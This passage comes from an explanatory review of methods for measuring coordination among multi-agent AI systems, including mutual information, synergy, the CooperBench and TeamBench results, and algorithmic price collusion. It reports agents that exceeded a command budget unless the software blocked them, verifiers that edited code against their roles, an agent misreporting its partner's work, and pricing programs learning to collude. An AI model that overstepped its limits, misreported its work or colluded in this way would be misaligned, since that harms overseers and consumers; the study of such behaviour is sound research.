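They also recommend dividing the count of each event by the number of opportunities for it. When they gave a team more jobs, the total number of conflicts rose, but the number per job changed less and sometimes fell. Adding agents, however, generally increased the pressure on the team, because more agents had to choose at the same time.

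Event counts are easy to interpret, but someone has to decide in advance which events to count. Clashes and blocked moves are obvious candidates in all three tasks, which involve moving around a map, but agents that negotiate or write software together have no equally obvious events. A statistical measure of how the agents' actions are related can reduce the need to make this choice.

### Mutual information

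*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the actions $X$ and $Y$ of two agents, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the agents take actions $x$ and $y$ together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities of each action separately. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. The value is 0 exactly when the actions are independent, so that seeing one says nothing about the other.

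Some training methods reward agents for high mutual information. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that this encourages coordination by making each agent less uncertain about the others' behaviour. In *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020), agents trained this way did better than ordinary learners in a game about a shared resource. According to that paper, a major limitation is that information about the other agents is hard to separate from information about the environment.

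A traffic light shows why this is difficult. Suppose two drivers on the same road approach a light that is green half the time. Both go on green and stop on red. The two possible outcomes each have probability 0.5, while each driver separately goes half the time, so the mutual information is

$$2\times 0.5\times\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.5\times0.5}=1\text{ bit}$$

The mutual information between the two drivers' actions is the highest possible with two actions to choose from, although neither driver pays any attention to the other. Once the colour of the light is known, one driver's action reveals nothing more about the other's, and the mutual information falls to 0. The same holds for any agents that see the same state and then choose separately.

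Controlling for the state of the world does not always remove the effect of a shared cause. In *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents learn to follow a shared random signal that carries no information about the state. In the two-lever game, such a signal would supply the missing coin flip, and the agents' actions would share 1 bit of information even though the state never changes. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how a shared random variable can produce any chosen correlation between two agents' actions in a given state. To tell whether agents respond to each other, an evaluator therefore has to account for everything they share, including signals and software defaults such as the tie-breaking rule in the predator–prey study.

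Mutual information can also be 0 when coordination is perfect. Two agents that always pull lever A match every time, but their actions never vary, so observing one gives no new information about the other.

Combining data from several training runs would change this result. If half the pairs always pull A and half always pull B, the pooled actions have 1 bit of mutual information, because one agent's action reveals which run it came from, but the value within each run is still 0. The seed has the same effect as the traffic light, so evaluators should calculate mutual information separately for each run.

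### Messages that nobody uses

The same problems arise when agents can send messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where a message changes what another agent does. They trained agents on small games with a message channel and found signalling without listening, because the agents' messages revealed their next actions but had no effect on their partners.

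Mutual information can also fail to detect communication that agents are using. Suppose the rewards for each combination of actions change at random every round. One agent truthfully announces its next action, and its partner chooses the best reply. For the same message, the best reply is sometimes the first action and sometimes the second, depending on that round's rewards. Averaged over many rounds, the mutual information between message and reply is 0, even though the partner uses every message.

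Lowe and colleagues propose to measure listening by intervention. The evaluator holds the situation fixed, changes the message, and records how the probabilities of the partner's actions shift. The evaluator averages over situations only after measuring the effect in each one, so that the effects don't cancel out.

The same test works for actions that another agent can see. If an evaluator makes one driver stop at a green light and the other driver still goes, the second driver was responding to the light. In the lever game, the agents act simultaneously, so no such test can detect a response.

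### Information that only appears in combination

The example with changing rewards involves information that no part reveals alone. The simplest case is the *exclusive-or* of two actions, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose two agents each pull lever A or B at random, and the target is the exclusive-or of their actions. Knowing one action leaves the target as uncertain as before, so each action alone gives 0 bits of information about it. The two actions together determine the target, so they give 1 bit.

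*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about a target $Y$ into four parts. *Redundant* information $R$ is available from either source. The *unique* information $U_1$ or $U_2$ is available from only one of them. *Synergistic* information $S$ is available only from both together. The parts have to satisfy

$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$$
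$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so in general the data do not determine the answer. In simple cases they do, as long as no part can be negative:

| Target | First agent alone | Second agent alone | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of a light that both obey | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit redundant |
| The first agent's action, with the second acting at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique |
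| Whether two random agents pull different levers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit synergistic |
| Whether two independent workers both succeed, each half the time | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Depends on the definition |

A common definition sets $R$ equal to the smaller of the two single-agent values. For the two workers, this gives 0.31 bits of redundant information, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. But the workers are independent, so it seems odd that they share any information. If $R$ is 0 instead, each worker has 0.31 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.19 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, define synergy as how much someone could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either worker's own result, which gives 0.31 bits.

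Synergy is above zero under all three definitions here, although neither worker adapts to the other. The interaction contrast has the same weakness on this kind of task, because the team succeeds only if both workers do.

In the lever game, the reward depends on whether the two agents pull the same lever, so the actions of two random agents carry 1 bit of synergistic information about the team's score. The actions of two agents that always pull A carry none, because their score never varies. Synergy about the score is therefore higher for the pair that does not coordinate than for the pair that always succeeds. It describes how the score depends on the actions, which may have more to do with the rules of the game than with anything the agents learned.

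### Ten language models and a hidden number

Predicting a group's future behaviour avoids part of this problem, since the rules alone do not determine what the agents will do next. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) takes this approach with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

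Identical agents do badly at this game. If all ten pick the same number, the total is always a multiple of ten. If all ten lower their guesses after hearing "too high", the total can fall too far and then swing back and forth. To reach most targets, some agents have to adjust their guesses differently from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
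- **Persona:** each agent also received a short description of a person, with a name, a job and a personality.
- **Persona and reasoning about others:** the agents received personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guess to complement the group.

For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. If the target is 230, an equal share is 23, so a guess of 25 becomes +2. The sum of these deviations is the group's error. Riedl then sorted the values into high and low and applied several tests.

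One test asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual agents do. If $V_t$ is the error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s deviation, the test calculates

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive value suggests synergy, but a negative value is inconclusive because information that all ten agents share counts once in the first term and up to ten times in the sum.

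Another test measures, for each pair of agents, how much synergistic information their current guesses give about their next pair of guesses. The group's result is the median over all 45 pairs. Riedl also measured how well sets of three agents predict the next group error, and whether all three predict it better than the best two.

### What the shuffles remove

These calculations can give positive values by chance, so Riedl repeated them on data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but removes any lasting difference between agents. The other rearranges short blocks of rounds, so each agent keeps its own guesses but longer patterns over time disappear. If the original value is higher than nearly all the shuffled values, the data probably contain the kind of pattern that the shuffle removed.

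The shuffles are especially important here because all ten agents get the same feedback. Like the traffic light, "too high" can make their next guesses move together even if no agent thinks about the others. As a further check, Riedl simulated agents that only follow the midpoint rule and removed from the data the behaviour those agents would produce.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and reasoning about others |
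|---|---|---|---|
| Group error test, *p*-value for a positive median | $1.5\times10^{-16}$ | $6.6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information from three agents, *p*-value for a positive median | 0.97 | 0.85 | $3.5\times10^{-14}$ |

The groups showed signs of synergy in all three conditions. Agents with personas differed from each other more consistently than agents without them, and the instruction to reason about others increased these differences. The guesses of three agents predicted the next group error better than in the shuffled data only when the agents had that instruction. Riedl interprets this as a change from a collection of individuals to a stable group with shared goals and complementary roles.

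Other results make this interpretation less certain. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions, so the groups that seemed better organised were not clearly better at the game. In those groups, a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair, which suggests that the agents mostly shared the same information. Their condition also had the smallest percentage of groups with significant synergy between pairs.

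The evidence from individual groups is weak too. On the group error test, only about 3.5% of groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, while chance would produce about 5%. Combining the *p*-values from all the groups gave a highly significant result. But small shifts in many groups or extreme values in a few can produce such a result, so it does not show that a typical group had synergy.

Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination (*p* = 0.014), which fits the idea that a group needs both different roles and a common direction. Riedl also estimated how much the instruction to reason about others improved success by increasing synergy. The estimate was positive, but its 95% confidence interval just reached zero.

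Results varied across four other models from 2024 and 2025. Groups using Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen3 succeeded in 51% to 75% of games, depending on the model and condition. Groups using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in only 5.5% to 14%, yet the combined test for synergy between pairs was also highly significant for them, which shows that groups can have synergy and still fail.

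Qwen3 also had unusual difficulty interpreting the feedback. When an agent heard that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, it sometimes reasoned in circles, looking for a whole number in between, even though the feedback was about the total and other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to tell the Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

Riedl's experiment concerns how the agents' behaviour fits together when the task forces them to act as a group. Riedl does not claim that ten agents do better than one. A single agent that could name the total itself would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by repeatedly halving the range. Riedl also does not treat synergy as evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness, since much simpler systems produce it too.

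### Too little data

Mutual information is hard to estimate from short games because small samples contain accidental patterns. Suppose three agents and a target are all independent coin flips, so the true mutual information is 0. After ten rounds, the simplest estimate averages about 0.1 bits between one agent and the target, and about 0.5 bits between all three agents and the target. The three agents have eight possible combinations of actions, and most of these appear once or not at all, so each combination that appears tends to look like a good predictor of whatever happened to follow it.

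Riedl reduced this problem by using only two categories, correcting the estimates and comparing them with shuffled data, but which groups showed synergy still depended on the details of the analysis. With three categories, when Riedl removed a straight-line trend from the data, the synergy between pairs was significant in the plain and persona groups but not in the groups that reasoned about others. Only the groups that reasoned about others had significant synergy when Riedl instead removed the behaviour of the simulated midpoint agents. Riedl considers the second comparison stricter because it removes patterns that agents could produce simply by following the feedback.

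Game length is another difficulty because groups stop when they find the target, so unsuccessful groups provide more data and have more time to develop stable patterns. Riedl therefore repeated the group error test using only the early rounds. Both the plain groups and the groups that reasoned about others showed significant synergy with data up to round 15, but only the groups that reasoned about others did with data up to round 10.

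### A proposed standard

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should use partial information decomposition whenever they claim that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. "Synergy" can now mean that a team beats its best member, that a team beats independent agents, or that people and AI systems complement each other. Without a common definition, researchers cannot compare these claims or disagree about them clearly. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. One of their main examples is Riedl's guessing experiment.

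Separating information into different kinds is useful even without an exact calculation. High mutual information between the agents and a group outcome could mean that every agent has the same information or that each contributes a different piece. Losing one agent may do little harm in the first case and a lot in the second.

But the random lever pair is a problem for the criterion. Its actions carry synergistic, task-relevant information about the reward, even though the agents learned nothing and have no connection with each other. Riedl and Rosas present synergy as a necessary condition, and their guidelines ask researchers to compare the result with a suitable baseline and rule out other explanations. Distinguishing coordination from the structure of the task depends largely on these extra requirements.

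Another objection is that researchers have several competing definitions of redundancy, some with incompatible aims. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose and recommend checking the result with a second definition. The choice can make a substantial difference. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, about 32% of groups had significant synergy between pairs in the main analysis, but 20% did when Riedl changed both the definition of redundancy and the correction for small samples.

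The full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more variables because the number of separate parts grows so fast. Researchers can examine pairs or triplets of agents instead, as Riedl did, but they will miss any pattern that appears only in larger sets of agents. Other measures give a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy. These are easier to calculate, but a balance near zero could mean that both are absent or that both are large.

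In response to the view that simpler measures would be enough, Riedl and Rosas agree that researchers should keep using them, and see the decomposition mainly as a way to explain what each one captures. In their guidelines, they ask researchers to state which agents or components they treated as the parts, which outcome they tried to predict and over what time, how much data they had, and what their shuffling preserved. They also ask researchers to test their software on cases with known answers, including the exclusive-or.

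The guidelines also warn against drawing causal conclusions from observed synergy alone. To find out whether something causes coordination, researchers have to change it, as Riedl did by assigning groups to different prompts. To test whether one agent responds to another, the evaluator needs a more direct change, such as replacing an action or message that the other agent sees while keeping everything else the same. This is easy in a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator has to run both versions many times before attributing a difference to the change.

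## Language-model teams compared with a single agent

Riedl's guessing game required ten language models to act as a group, but one agent could do most of the jobs that people give such models. That agent's score is the *solo baseline* for the team. In the two-lever game, a solo agent would hold both levers, match every time and score 1, while two agents that pull at random average 0.5. Dividing the work can therefore create a coordination problem that one agent would not have, but it can also help, because several agents can work at the same time and check each other's results.

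### What has to be equal

A fair comparison gives the team and the single agent the same work. If an agent gets one software feature right 70% of the time, and its successes on different features are independent, it gets two features right 49% of the time. A pair of agents that delivers both features in 49% of tasks therefore does as well as the single agent would on the same tasks, but it would look much worse than a single agent tested on one feature at a time.

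A fair comparison also gives the team and the single agent the same computing budget, often measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A solo agent that succeeds in half its attempts will succeed at least once in two independent attempts 75% of the time. A team that uses twice as many tokens should therefore have to beat two solo attempts, with a realistic way of choosing between them. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) examines when dividing a fixed budget among many agents works better than using it to make one agent stronger.

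The relevant budget is the team's total token use. In application-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that average tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept increasing. If one agent uses 400,000 tokens on a job and a team of eight uses 100,000 each, the team's average per agent is three-quarters lower, but its total is twice as high.

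Telling agents about a limit may not keep them within it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, ran three-agent teams on a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs when they were only told about it, and in four of five when they could also see the running total. They consistently stayed within it only when the software blocked the 21st command.

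Agents that work in parallel can finish sooner for the same number of tokens. A short deadline therefore favours the team, while comparing only success rates ignores speed, which may be the team's main advantage. Tools and instructions can also favour the team if its members get detailed roles and a shared task list while the single agent gets a bare prompt. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent equipped with a team's skills can come close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens.

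Differences in information usually favour the solo agent, because it sees everything while each team member may see only a part. In another of Heng's experiments, a model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the event that determined the right answer. With the event hidden, it solved 12 to 17, and neither longer reasoning, voting nor dividing the model into roles did significantly better than chance. A team has a coordination problem if it fails because nobody passed on a fact. But if no member could have known the fact, comparing the team with a better-informed solo agent doesn't show how well the members coordinate.

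### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same open-source library. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and saw only its own feature's description, but the two could exchange messages at any time. In the solo baseline, one agent implemented both features.

The researchers wrote 199 features and grouped them into pools, each based on one version of a library. Each pair of features from the same pool is a task, for a total of 652 tasks. They also wrote a joint solution for each pool, so they knew that the features could coexist. In 77.3% of tasks, however, the separate reference solutions conflict.

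To score a pair, the evaluation software combines the two agents' changes and tests the result:

1. It merges the changes with Git, a standard tool for combining versions of a program.
2. If that does not produce code that passes the tests, it tries again, keeping both agents' lines wherever they conflict.
3. If that fails too, a small language model tries to resolve the remaining conflicts.
4. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

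Dividing the published numbers of successes by 652 gives these rates:

| Model | Solo | Pair | Difference, in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues give two figures for the loss. In the text, they put the success rate of GPT-5 and Claude pairs at about 25%, around 50% lower than the solo rate. In the abstract, they report success rates 30% lower on average, and the *CooperBench* abstract on the ICLR website also has "a 30% average drop".

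The 50% figure is a relative fall, and it matches the average for the three strongest models. The average over all five should be smaller, because the weakest models had less to lose, but in the table it is 43%, not 30%. The 30% cannot be a difference in percentage points either, because the average difference is 15 points and the largest is 22. In an appendix that weights each difficulty level equally, the loss is 41%. The published counts are therefore more reliable than either headline figure.

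### Where the pairs lost

The comparison favours the pair in one respect, because each agent could take up to 100 actions, giving a pair up to 200. But raising the limit did not improve results, so the extra actions probably helped little.

In other respects the comparison favours the solo agent, which is given both features and can test them together. Neither member of a pair has access to the merged code before the final tests. The merging method alone substantially changes the pairs' success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with the ordinary merge, 26.6% when the software could also keep both sides' lines, and 27.9% with the language model's help.

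Messages did not raise the success rate. With messages switched off, GPT-5 pairs still succeeded in 27.9% of tasks, although they had more merge conflicts. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function. They needed to agree on a meaning, as in Cat & Dog, but most of the more than 3,000 words they exchanged were about which lines each would edit. One agent then reported the wrong default value for the other's option, and neither noticed.

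Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what a partner had clearly told them, 32% to broken promises and 26% to poor communication. They conclude that the models lack social intelligence. The separate workspaces may also be part of the explanation, because an agent could not check whether its partner had made a promised change.

### More agents on 46 tasks

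Khatua and colleagues also tested larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The two-agent result is far above the rate for the full benchmark, so these tasks were unusually easy. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 46, which suggests the three team sizes did not all have the same number of valid runs.

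Larger teams may also have had more work to do. In the standard setting, each agent has its own feature. If that was also true here, and each feature succeeded independently at the rate that gives 68.6% for two, all three features would succeed 57% of the time and all four 47%. More than half of each observed fall could then come from the extra features rather than from coordination problems. Solo baselines with three and four features would show how much of the fall the extra features explain.

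### A rerun with a newer model

A rerun from May 2026 had different results. The CooperBench report on it lists no authors, but its data are in the project's account on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The agents used OpenAI's Codex coding software and a model deployment labelled "gpt-5.5-hao". The label suggests GPT-5.5, but whoever sets up a deployment can choose its name.

| Setting | Tasks passed | Rate | Median time |
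|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pair with shared Git | 329 of 645 | 51.0% | 3 min 26 s |
| Solo | 362 of 652 | 55.5% | 3 min 50 s |
| Structured team | 390 of 636 | 61.3% | 4 min 23 s |
| Structured team without the protocol | 403 of 651 | 61.9% | 4 min 6 s |

The gap between solo and plain pair was 20 points for GPT-5 in January and only 4.5 points here. A better model may have helped narrow the gap, but the paired agents could now also fetch each other's code through Git, and the coding software was different.

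Shared code created a new kind of failure. In 32% of tasks, both agents in the plain pair submitted identical code, which typically contained only one of the two features. If the two versions conflicted, the software tested only the first agent's version, so the second feature was missing. The January procedure would have done more to combine them.

The structured team has a lead and a member, who share a task list and a page for notes. Each implements one feature. The lead then adds the member's work to its own and runs the tests again, so one agent sees the whole program before submission, as in the solo setting. On a 50-task subset, the full team passed 31 tasks. Without the notes it passed 15 of 46, and without the task list it passed 20 of 48. The *protocol*, a set of rules for communication between the agents, made no clear difference.

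The report has no token counts, so it is unclear whether the structured team would beat a solo agent with the same budget. The running times suggest that the team used more tokens. The member typically worked for 2 minutes 12 seconds and the lead for 4 minutes 23 seconds, which adds up to about 1.7 times the solo agent's median. The solo runs were also on busier computers, so the true ratio is probably higher. A fairer comparison would give the solo agent a second attempt or a final round of checking.

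### How much the rerun establishes

If every task were independent and the settings had used different tasks, the standard error of the difference between two success rates would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of tasks. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side.

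The solo agent beat the plain pair by 4.5 points, with a standard error of 2.8 and an interval from −0.9 to 9.9, so even on these assumptions the data do not show that plain pairs are worse. The structured team beat the solo agent by 5.8 points, with a standard error of 2.7 and an interval from 0.4 to 11.2, which just excludes zero.

The second result depends on 16 tasks for which the structured team has no recorded outcome. If they all count as failures, the team's rate falls to 59.8% and its lead to 4.3 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 9.7.

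The calculation also treats 652 tasks as 652 separate pieces of evidence, although they reuse the same 199 features. The largest pool has 12 features, which make 66 tasks, and any three of those features appear in 30 of the tasks. The structured team passed only 28 more tasks than the solo agent. If the solo agent consistently misread three feature descriptions that the team understood, that could account for the whole lead, and it would tell us little about how the two would compare on new features. (Cross-play scores have a similar problem when they share agents.)

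Statisticians often estimate the effect of such grouping by multiplying the squared standard error by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tasks in a pool and $\rho$ is the correlation between the team's advantage on two tasks from the same pool. With 34 equal pools, $m$ is about 19. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the standard error from 2.7 to 3.8 points and widen the interval to between −1.6 and 13.2. The real pools are unequal, with two libraries, Jinja and Click, supplying 250 of the 652 tasks, and this would raise the standard error further.

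An unpaired comparison can also overstate the uncertainty, because both settings used the same tasks and tend to fail on the hard ones. Suppose both settings had results for all 652 tasks and the team succeeded on 28 more than the solo agent. If only 100 tasks had different outcomes, 64 in the team's favour and 36 in the solo agent's, the standard error of the paired difference would be 1.5 percentage points before any allowance for pools. If 300 tasks had different outcomes and the lead were still 28, it would be 2.7 points.

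A proper analysis therefore needs the result of every task in both settings, a rule for missing results, and a record of which pool each task belongs to, so that the analyst can resample whole pools instead of single tasks. Identifying the pools takes some care, because Khatua and colleagues usually give their number as 34 but mention 52 task sets in an appendix. Repeated runs of each task would show how much results vary when the same agents try again. The CooperBench report comes with a results file for each configuration, so part of this analysis should already be possible.

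### When the checker does someone else's job

A team can also pass a task because one member did everyone's work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of three. The *planner* reads the full requirements but can't change the program. The *executor* changes the program but sees only a short summary. The *verifier* checks the executor's work against the requirements and decides whether to approve it. Each runs in a separate container, and the operating system blocks it from accessing anything outside its role.

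The researchers compared these enforced roles with roles that existed only in the prompts, using 25 tasks, three model families and two seeds. The seeds set the details of each task and do not involve training.

| | Roles in prompts only | Enforced roles |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Verifier's attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Times the executor made plans | 261 | 416 |
| Average share of turns that broke a role's rules | 6.4% | 6.2% |

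The verifier tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often when the rule against it was only in the prompt as when the rule was enforced, but the pass rates were nearly the same. With enforcement, the verifiers interfered less, but the executors, who could no longer see the full requirements, did more of the planning, so the agents did not keep to their roles better overall.

The nearly equal pass rates also do not rule out an effect of enforcement on success. With about 150 runs on each side, the 95% interval for the 2.2-point difference extends roughly 11 points either way if the runs are independent, which they may not be because they share just 25 tasks.

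The verifiers were poor at catching failures. In a separate experiment with mixed teams, they approved 49% of the failing submissions they gave a verdict on. In a test on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

### Does a team help where a solo agent is weak?

On the same 155 tasks, the full team scored only 0.5 points more than the solo agent on average. Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks into five equal groups by solo score. The team outscored the solo agent by 15.7 points in the lowest-scoring group and by 8.8 in the next, but trailed it by between 6.8 and 10.1 points in the other three. Kim and colleagues suggest that planning helps when a solo agent is making little progress, while a verifier can spoil work that was already nearly right.

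Some of this pattern would appear even if the team and the solo agent were equally good. If each had an independent 50% chance of passing any task and made one attempt, the team would seem 50 points better on tasks the solo agent failed and 50 points worse on tasks it passed. Using the same noisy solo score to sort the tasks and to calculate the team's advantage exaggerates the contrast. An evaluator can avoid this by sorting the tasks with one set of solo runs and comparing the team with a separate set.

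TeamBench also includes a *restricted* condition, in which one agent does all the work but never sees the full requirements. This shows how much the missing information costs, and gives a measure of how much of that cost the team recovers:

$$\frac{S_{\text{team}}-S_{\text{restricted}}}{S_{\text{solo}}-S_{\text{restricted}}}$$

If the solo agent scores 0.8, the restricted agent 0.4 and the team 0.7, the team has recovered three-quarters of the loss. The measure makes sense only if the solo agent does better than the restricted one. On the 90-task leaderboard, several models did the opposite:

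| Model | Solo | Restricted | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |

Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-5.4 had the largest team gains over solo, between 15 and 20 points. But none of their teams beat a single agent that had less information than the solo agent. The solo scores therefore look too low, and the gains may reflect a weak baseline more than teamwork.

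One possible cause is that the solo agent had to write a sign-off file at the end and the restricted agent did not. Kim and colleagues noticed that several leading models often left out this file even when their work was correct. They say they counted such runs as passes, so either they missed some or something else held the solo agents back. The 155-task comparison used a different model and gave partial credit, so this problem may affect it less.

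### Five ways to organise the same models

An earlier study with the same first author compared more kinds of task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using the same prompts and tools throughout. They compared a solo agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
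- **Centralised:** a lead agent hands out work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents discuss the task until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates and the best and worst team results for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Solo | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
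| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news, and a lead agent combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a solo agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned finding the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

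Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the solo agent the same maximum total number of reasoning steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than the solo agent. They also describe this as matching total tokens, but they report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the solo agent when performance was equal. A limit on steps does not guarantee equal token use, because some steps use far more tokens than others and a system can stop before it reaches the limit. Extra tokens may therefore explain part of the gain in financial analysis, but they cannot explain why the teams did so badly in Minecraft.

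The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation. They concluded that adding agents tends to hurt once a solo agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because it is a ratio of two estimated effects, one of which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The benchmarks fit the rule loosely. Solo agents scored below 45% on three of them, but teams made large gains on only one of those three. Decentralised teams also gained slightly on office tasks, the benchmark where solo agents scored highest. How well a task divides into parts appears to matter at least as much as the solo success rate.

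For combinations that the researchers had held back, the model correctly predicted the best way of organising the agents 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It predicted the scores themselves less well, accounting for about 37% of their variation.

None of this shows what happens when a person takes part in the task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers have so far derived such scaling rules without a user. It argues that anyone who proposes a team for tasks with a user should have to show that the team beats a single agent.

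## Unwanted coordination that appears when agents run together

Coordination can also be unwanted. For example, if two shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high together, the shops earn more and their customers pay more. Agents that an operator runs side by side as independent workers may also start working together on something nobody asked for. In such cases, a high joint score can be a bad sign, and testing each agent by itself may not reveal the problem.

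### Why separate approval does not carry over

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns 10, and if both choose low, each earns 6. If only one chooses low, it earns 13 and the other earns 2. One seller uses a program that starts high and then copies the price its rival charged the day before.

A regulator who tests this program against a rival that always charges the low price will see it charge the high price once in 100 days, which looks competitive. But two copies of the program charge the high price on all 100 days, and each earns 1,000 instead of 600. To keep charging the high price, each program needs a partner that matches its prices, access to that partner's prices, and a history of high prices to copy. The regulator's test gave the program access to its rival's prices, but it lacked a matching partner and a history of high prices.

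A different individual test, against a rival that always charges the high price, would have revealed the program's tendency to collude. The program keeps charging the high price too, although switching to the low price would earn it 13 a day instead of 10. Single-agent tests can therefore reveal this tendency, but only if the evaluator guesses which partner will trigger it.

Agents approved separately can also cause harm as a group because rare individual failures add up. If an agent does something harmful in 1 run out of 1,000, a short test will probably miss it. If 1,200 such agents each run once without interacting, the chance that at least one does it is $1-0.999^{1200}$, or about 70%. An evaluator has to allow for this before blaming a group's bad behaviour on coordination.

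### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to and without exchanging messages. This matters for competition policy, which typically targets explicit agreements between companies.

In their main simulation, two sellers offer similar but not identical products, which cost 1 per unit to supply. In every period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the period before. Each seller is a program that uses Q-learning, like the independent predators described earlier. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program stores 3,375 values, one for each of its 15 prices after each pair. Each program starts by choosing prices at random and does so less often over time.

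Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session normally ended once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. They then compared the sellers' profits with two benchmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, and $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive price of about 1.47. If the sellers met only once, neither would gain by changing its price alone from that level. $\pi^M$ is the profit if the sellers act like a single monopolist, which roughly doubles the margin over cost. The *profit gain* $\Delta$ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

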